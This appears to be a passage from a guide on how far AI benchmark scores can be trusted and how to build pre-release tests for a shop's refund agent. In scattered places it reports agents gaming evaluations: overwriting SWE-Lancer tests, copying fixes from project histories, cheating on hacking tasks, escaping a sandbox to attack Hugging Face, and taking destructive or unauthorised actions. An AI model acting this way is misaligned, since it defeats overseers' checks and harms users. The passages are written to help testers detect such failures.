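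One task, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software, and under a tight memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit favours agents that use less memory, and whether that is fair depends on the machines the customer owns.

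The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. Anthropic's own models compete on these leaderboards, but the advice applies equally to their narrow leads.

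### o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days. No earlier model had passed 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the announcement livestream that o3 had scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computation on each problem.

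OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, tested the model on that benchmark and published a score of about 10% on 18 April.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 15 points. If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late 2024, its score has a standard error of 3.2 points. Epoch AI's score, on 290 problems, has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 3.7 points, and the gap is four times that.

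Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing or a different set of problems. The different problems alone probably don't account for the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 right answers. The later collection also had ten public problems, so o3 could have solved at most 39 in total. If all 180 earlier problems remained in that collection, o3 could have solved at most 22% of them, even if all 39 were from the earlier set.

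The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. It reported that the public version was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's 25% figure may well have been accurate for a system that customers could not buy.

Before this rerun, FrontierMath had already caused a different dispute, which Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI disclosed the funding in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not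 known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50. That set was still unfinished in January 2025, so it could not have served as a check on the December score. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement publicly. It was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and admitted it should have done so more systematically.

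OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told contributors that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it without running its own test. The 10% score in that test, in April, is some evidence that the model had not learned the solutions in training, since it should otherwise have scored far higher. However, the prerelease model could have been trained differently.

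FrontierMath scores have since risen almost to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section. Tier 4 problems are much harder than the ones o3 attempted in 2024. The section now has 43 problems, so a score of 98% means missing about one.

FrontierMath has changed over time, so scores from different years are hard to compare. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they had begun to run out of them. In January 2026, it found that its grader had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong, which had lowered five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scores by about 2 points each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A tester who tried to reproduce an old score on the new version might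 blame the developer for a difference caused by the corrections.

Epoch AI has also helped to build a test that leaves models far more room to improve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. Because the budget and scaffold are public, outsiders can rerun the test under the same conditions.

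### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes two official scores for the same model. Its current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. Models score higher when they need fewer actions, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished it. This baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes people who didn't finish the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

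In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal scaffold and must decide which notes to carry from one move to the next. The adapted setup uses the memory features a developer built for its own models.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

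OpenAI argued for adapted setups in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), before either Astra model came out. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex already do both, so the adapted score is closer to what their users get.

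The adapted setup can also be cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best standard run. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup. In the standard setup, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in notes that the scaffold keeps.

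ARC Prize defends its standard setup by arguing that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between developers and that a future system with human-like general intelligence ought to cope with these conditions. The setup also still separates the models. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points in the standard setup but by only 2.5 in the adapted one, where both are near the maximum. Faisal reports that a third model, Claude Fable 5.2, leads on the standard setup at 81.2%.

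Even a uniform setup may not be neutral. The Decoder reports that one point of contention is whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked useful features.

Both scores are correct, but they suit different buyers. The adapted score is more useful to a company that will use the model inside OpenAI's products or with the same memory features switched on. A company that plans to connect several developers' models to a simple scaffold of its own would learn more from the standard scores. Either way, the scores being compared have to come from the same setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison that spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very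 large improvement over Sol.

### Choosing the best of several results

A real result can still mislead if the developer picked it from many. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 models with a ranking on LMArena, a leaderboard where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta acknowledged that the version it had entered differed from the one developers could download. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results. This criticism doesn't necessarily apply to Meta's other scores. When Epoch AI tested Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, the score was 2.8 points below the published figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

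Picking the highest-scoring of several versions raises the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions with the same true ability, and luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. If the versions do differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, but its score will still be partly due to luck.

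Repeating only the low-scoring runs and keeping the better result can also raise a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present a scaffold that has models write each game's rules as a program and plan inside it. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model, Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclose this rule, so readers can allow for it. The 99% is the score of a system that used two models and retried its low-scoring games, all of which anyone could study beforehand.

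Published scores can also change after an announcement. TNW reports that the journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. OpenAI explained the changes by saying that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, scaffold and run.

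Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training and evaluation data, gives a more innocent explanation. He says versions and settings are often still changing in the last hours before a launch, and he proposes that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Some of the revisions to OpenAI's post favoured Anthropic's models, which fits his account better than deliberate inflation.

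Developers could remove most of the luck from a selected score by running the chosen version once more, on fresh questions if possible, and publishing that result whatever it is.

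## Judging whether a score supports the claim made from it

Suppose the buyer's rerun of GPQA Diamond agrees with the developer's score of 85%. The buyer knows that the model answers the test's 198 questions well. The announcement probably goes further and credits the model with "graduate-level reasoning", as Anthropic has done for Claude, and a sales page may add that the model can do a research assistant's work. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same score can be good evidence for one of these three claims and almost no evidence for another.

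### From right answers to an ability to a job

The claim that the model can answer questions of this kind needs the least evidence. The answer key has to be right, the questions have to be a fair sample of their kind, and the model must not have seen them in training. If all that holds, an 85% score on GPQA Diamond is impressive, because experts with PhDs get 65% and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

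Anyone testing whether the model has scientific reasoning must first define it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. For GPQA, the first is the loose idea of scientific reasoning, including everything people mean by it. The second is an explicit definition, such as "working out the answer to an unfamiliar problem from known principles". The third is the instrument, here the questions and answer key, and the fourth is the marks for individual answers. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument.

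A written definition makes the gaps in the evidence easier to see. A model can sometimes get a GPQA question right by remembering a fact or, because the test is multiple-choice, by ruling out the other options. A tester could remove the options, or change a detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The model should also do well on other tests of reasoning, including some in fields that GPQA leaves out.

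A claim that lacks support may still be true. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that solving olympiad problems doesn't establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires adaptability and common sense. GPT-6 Astra has since solved two open conjectures on FrontierMath Erdős, and that is much better evidence of mathematical ability than any olympiad score.

GPQA doesn't test whether a model can find papers, notice that an instrument is faulty or ask what the professor meant, all of which are part of a research assistant's job. To show that the model will do a job, the tester needs a sample of the actual work, done by the product with its scaffold and judged by the people who would normally accept or reject it. Even good work samples don't show that the product saves anyone time. Showing that requires a trial in the workplace.

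### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified looks much more like a job than GPQA does, because its 500 problems come from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the repair, but is not given the tests that will grade its work. It must pass all of these tests, some of which check that the fault is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

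OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In about 49, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem concerns Pylint, a tool that checks code for errors. The tests for that problem require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

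In about 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but its tests cover three. The other seven or so problems had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. These made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and OpenAI chose them because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound problems, and the benchmark would have almost no room left to show improvement.

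Models do solve some of the flawed problems, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that its training data covered the project's later history.

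This is contamination, and OpenAI looked for it in other models too. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

Faulty tests lower a score by counting correct repairs as failures, while contamination raises it by letting a model pass with a remembered repair it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%, so its official score of 80% looks too low. But suppose it solved 60 of those 369 only because it remembered the answers. Then it solved only 309 of the 418 unaided, or 74%, and the official score is too high. OpenAI showed that models remember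 some of the repairs, but did not show how many points this adds to their scores.

The two errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly. A model that has memorized a project's history can guess the names that faulty tests require, so scores on the flawed problems partly measure memorization. Once the leading models have solved nearly all the sound problems, their ranking depends increasingly on the flawed ones.

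OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had a commercial reason to want the benchmark dropped, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published the problems and model outputs, and its evidence of contamination covers its own models too.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built by the data company Scale AI. Contamination seemed rarer there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026.

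OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

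If models could never pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%. Yet the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. By the researcher's count, at least 56 of those were broken, and by the engineers' count, at least 105. The 84% ceiling for SWE-bench Verified also assumes that models can't pass broken tasks, so it could be wrong too.

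Some broken tasks are too easy to pass because their tests are incomplete and accept partial repairs. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A model can do this without having seen the answer in training, so checking only for contamination would miss it.

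In May 2026, Datacurve audited the graders of SWE-bench Pro and its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI model judge the results. SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. DeepSWE's error rates were 0.3% and 1.1%, respectively.

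These rates make it possible to estimate how far a score might be off. Let t be the share of tasks a model really solves. The graders accept 76% of its correct solutions and 8.5% of its wrong ones:

score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

A model that solves half the tasks would therefore score about 42%. A perfect model would score 76%, but models had reached 80.3% by July, so Datacurve's average rates can't hold for the best model on the whole benchmark. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the AI judge may have made mistakes. But both audits found far too many grading errors for a lead of two or three points to mean much.

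### Whether a project would accept the code

Even sound tests check only part of what a software project needs from a fix. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would accept code that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of it.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The repairs came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them who had written which repairs, though they may have recognised some.

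The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. METR treated this as the practical maximum and divided every model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The size of the gap depends on the 68%, which comes from 47 repairs. The standard-error formula implies that the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 82%. Putting those values into METR's averages gives a gap of 16 to 30 points, so there is still a gap at both ends of the range.

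Some rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault. METR got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a repair as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The difference is larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable than usual because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

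The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models are also old now. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes, so its scores should be better evidence for claims about useful code.

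OpenAI found many tests that reject correct repairs, which is hard to reconcile with METR's results. METR had maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one problem. METR did not choose these repairs at random, and they come from only three projects, so most of the flawed problems OpenAI found may be outside this sample. METR's review could also have missed some faulty tests, because a faulty test can reject a repair that deserved rejection anyway.

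### Graders without a human check

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that the grading of agent benchmarks is largely unassessed. It describes three stages at which a benchmark can lose validity: writing the tasks, simulating the users and grading the results. It gives each stage a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the values. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% of the validity is left (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

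Caban found no usable value for the grading stage of SWE-bench or the three other benchmarks in the analysis. Three of the four use fixed rules, which always give the same verdict on the same output, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, a grader that only looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

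Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters because graders often agree by luck. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

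Here, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17, which is much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of SWE-bench's grader with human judgment. Caban's paper, published five months later, therefore goes too far in saying that the benchmark's overall validity can't be computed until someone makes such a comparison. METR's adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the AI repairs and the maintainers accepted about 23%. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests, so the tests and maintainers agreed on about 65% of repairs. Chance alone would produce 46% agreement, so kappa is about 0.36.

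That is far below the 0.80 Caban proposes for tests used to decide whether to release a product. Some of the disagreement comes from the maintainers, who rejected a third of the human repairs, and the figure covers only three of the 12 projects. It still supports Caban's worry about unchecked graders, and it shows that researchers can measure the problem.

The multiplication is harder to defend, and Caban presents it as a conceptual model, not a theorem. The value for SWE-bench's tasks, 0.59, comes from a finding that better tests changed 41% of the Verified leaderboard, which doesn't mean that 41% of the tasks are invalid. Multiplying also ignores the direction of each error. Faulty tests that lower a model's score and contamination that raises it would both reduce the result. A buyer would learn more from a separate estimate of each error and its direction.

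Caban chose the survey's papers to illustrate different failings, so 26 out of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field. The broader figure, that 80% of the papers use agreement measures badly or not at all, is weaker. Caban and three AI models classified the papers independently, and their agreement on this judgment was only 0.55, below the paper's own minimum of 0.67. Caban acknowledges this and relies mainly on the count of 26, where agreement was 0.83.

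### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even with a perfect grader, an accuracy score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, designed for Artificial Analysis, that does. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models can't use search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. An AI grader, chosen because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

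The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the lower rate is Gemini 4 Argon's. Unlike the models in the example, these two also differ in accuracy.

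| | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 24 | 2 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 16 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Omniscience Index | 36 | 58 |

An advertisement that gave only accuracy would make these models look identical, although one gives twelve times as many wrong answers. Accuracy alone can also fail to show changes between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy.

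The hallucination rate is also easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The first model in the table has a rate of 59%, but of its 84 answers that are either correct or incorrect, 24, or 29%, are incorrect. A model with a low rate can also make many mistakes. When the test came out, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low rate of 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

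Developers may define the same term differently. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's much-revised launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave rates of 4.2% and 2%. Both are far below 51%, so OpenAI must have used a different definition or very different questions. A buyer should find out what a rate is a percentage of before comparing it with another.

Contamination doesn't seem to be a serious problem for this test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Models that had memorised the public questions would do better on them, but across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The results don't apply directly to a product with web search, or to users who never ask the model to withhold an answer when it is unsure.

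The Omniscience Index gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, but buyers can choose their own weights. On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, even though it has the highest overall score. The cautious model in the table gets 60 right and 2 wrong. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.2 is the better choice when 79 − 12k > 60 − 2k, or when k is below 1.9. Someone preparing for a quiz would probably choose Fable 5.2, while a pharmacist checking doses would want the model that more often declines to answer when it might be wrong.

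## Designing pre-release tests for an agent

Public benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but they rarely test the tasks its own product will handle. An online shop that sells kitchen equipment, for example, would have to build its own test for an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent would read customers' messages, look up orders, pay refunds and write replies, and it could pass a case to an employee.

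In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

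Another NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, is closer to the shop's problem because it covers tests built for a particular setting. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes its four stages: state the objectives, construct the evaluation, take the measurements and question the evidence. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agents out of its best-practice document because they raise extra questions about reliability, the scaffold and the sandbox, the closed-off environment where a tested agent runs.

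### Intended use and forbidden actions

Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent the kind of operating procedure a company would write for a junior employee. The shop's might look like this:

- The agent handles refund requests for orders placed on the shop's own website.
- It confirms the customer's identity before opening an order.
- It may pay up to $200, within 30 days of delivery, to the card that paid for the order.
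- It asks an employee to approve larger refunds and hands over any case the policy doesn't cover.
- It never pays for the same item twice, sends money to another account, opens another customer's records or deletes anything.

A tester can check every line of this, unlike an instruction to "use good judgement". The shop should also build the limits into its systems, so that the payment system rejects a $300 refund unless an employee has approved it. Testers then need to check both whether the agent attempts the payment and whether the block works.

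An agent can fail without misusing any tool. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the refund agent could similarly promise money that the policy doesn't allow. Pan and colleagues, however, count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks the information to decide and asks a person.

The shop could find more failures to test for in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access. The largest named category, at 43%, is overeagerness, which for the shop could mean an agent cancelling a whole order when the customer returns one pan. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because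 people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Choosing the tasks

The shop could begin with 150 refund requests picked at random from last year's messages, with spelling mistakes left in. A random sample will contain few unusual cases, so the testers could write 50 more. For example, a customer might want to return a gift without an order number, two customers might share a name, or the shop might have already refunded half the order.

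The added difficult cases make the test harder than an ordinary week of requests. Suppose the agent gets 144 of the 150 ordinary requests right (96%) and 30 of the 50 difficult ones (60%). Its raw score is 174 out of 200, or 87%. If difficult cases make up 4% of the shop's real requests, the agent's expected success rate is 0.96 × 96% + 0.04 × 60%, or about 95%. The shop should report the two groups separately, since readers couldn't tell from the 95% that the agent fails two in five difficult cases.

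Each task also needs a correct result to compare with the agent's. Two employees can decide every case independently, then discuss the ones where they disagree. Some of these disagreements will come from gaps in the refund policy.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, compiled a more complete list of checks called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. The checklist distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows the task was done. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

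The checklist includes a scripted solution that proves each task is possible and a review of odd results in a trial run. If the agent keeps failing an easy refund, the order may be missing from the test database. Suspiciously good results need checking too. In CVE-Bench, a test of computer hacking, agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the target server by a route the testers had accidentally left open. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

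Finally, the testers should prepare a second set of tasks in the same way and hide it from the people who write the agent's instructions. Those people will rewrite the instructions until the agent stops failing the first set. If the agent then scores 95% on the familiar tasks and 80% on the hidden ones, much of the improvement won't carry over to customers. Once the developers have studied the failures on the hidden tasks, the shop needs new ones. NIST has started a programme that tests AI models on data they haven't seen, for much the same reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

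### A safe copy of the shop

The agent needs a test environment where its mistakes do no harm. The shop can build one with a copy of its order database that uses invented names, a payment system that moves no money, and a mailbox that delivers no messages.

If the testers use last year's requests, the copied database may still contain the refund that an employee paid at the time, together with a note explaining why. An agent that finds the note can give the right answer without applying the policy. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases like this, where the agent gets information that it wouldn't have in the real situation. To prevent it, the testers must restore each order to its state when the customer wrote.

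The answer key also needs protection from the agent. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a machine where agents could write files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. They did not show that any published score was obtained this way.

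The copy should also reset after each task, or a refund issued in one test could make the customer in the next test ineligible. It should not depend on live websites. In the Chrome browser section of the OSWorld benchmark, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

A sandbox has to keep the agent in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK safety evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions online. A refund agent is much less likely to escape than an agent told to hack. The ordinary danger is that someone leaves a real payment password in the test settings and the agent refunds real customers.

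#### Tools that fail

Real payment systems time out, and a test in which every tool works won't show how the agent responds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes three variations on each task. Testers make tools fail, change harmless details of the environment such as date formats, and reword the request without altering its meaning. For each variation, they divide the agent's accuracy by its accuracy under normal conditions, capping the result at 1. If the refund agent's accuracy drops from 87% to 70% when tools fail, its fault robustness is about 0.80.

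The shop also needs to know what the extra failures were. Suppose the payment system sends the refund but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again without first checking the payment record pays the customer twice. An agent that hands the case to an employee takes up a few minutes of the shop's time. If the testers mark everything except a completed refund as a failure, the handover and the double payment lower the ratio by the same amount.

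### Testing the product that will ship

The tested agent should have the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and default settings that customers will get. The shop may also want to use elicitation to find out the most the agent can do, but customers won't benefit from a setting that is off by default.

Small differences in instructions can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked the records for cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The measured tendency to cheat was 33.0% with ordinary instructions and 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. A company that includes such a warning in the test but not in the product will therefore underestimate the product's tendency to cheat.

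The warning also increased cheating in four of the models, but that finding is weaker. The study has 1,518 records, which equals 22 models times 23 tasks times three versions of the instructions. Each model therefore apparently tried each task once per version, so a change in one or two tasks could be chance.

Test results can mislead if the agent has fewer or more permissions than the shipped version will have. If testers give it read-only access for safety, it can't make an unauthorised payment, so the test won't show whether the shipped version would. If they give it an administrator's account because that is quicker to set up, it may complete tasks that the shipped version can't.

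Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to the model, instructions, policy, tools or workflow and repeating the affected tests. For the refund agent, a new payment system means repeating every part of the test that involves a payment, and a new model probably means repeating the whole test.

### Graders

#### Checking the final state

The grader should start with the company's records, as with the airline's bookings. For a customer who returned a $40 pan, it should look for exactly one $40 refund to the original card and an order marked as returned. It should also confirm that nothing else changed, to catch an agent that refunds the pan but also deletes the customer's account.

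Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a grader accept every correct end state. If the policy lets the customer choose between a refund and a replacement, a grader that accepts only a refund will fail an agent that correctly sends a new pan.

The grader must also check whether the agent's action had its intended effect. One attack in CVE-Bench works by making a database pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where the database never ran it. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. A refund grader would have the same flaw if it checked for a payment request but not whether the payment went through.

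Test cases that vary too little also make results unreliable. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers, but always arranges the numbers in the same way. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from earlier work and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The shop would make the same mistake if every test order contained only one item.

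#### Running an agent that does nothing

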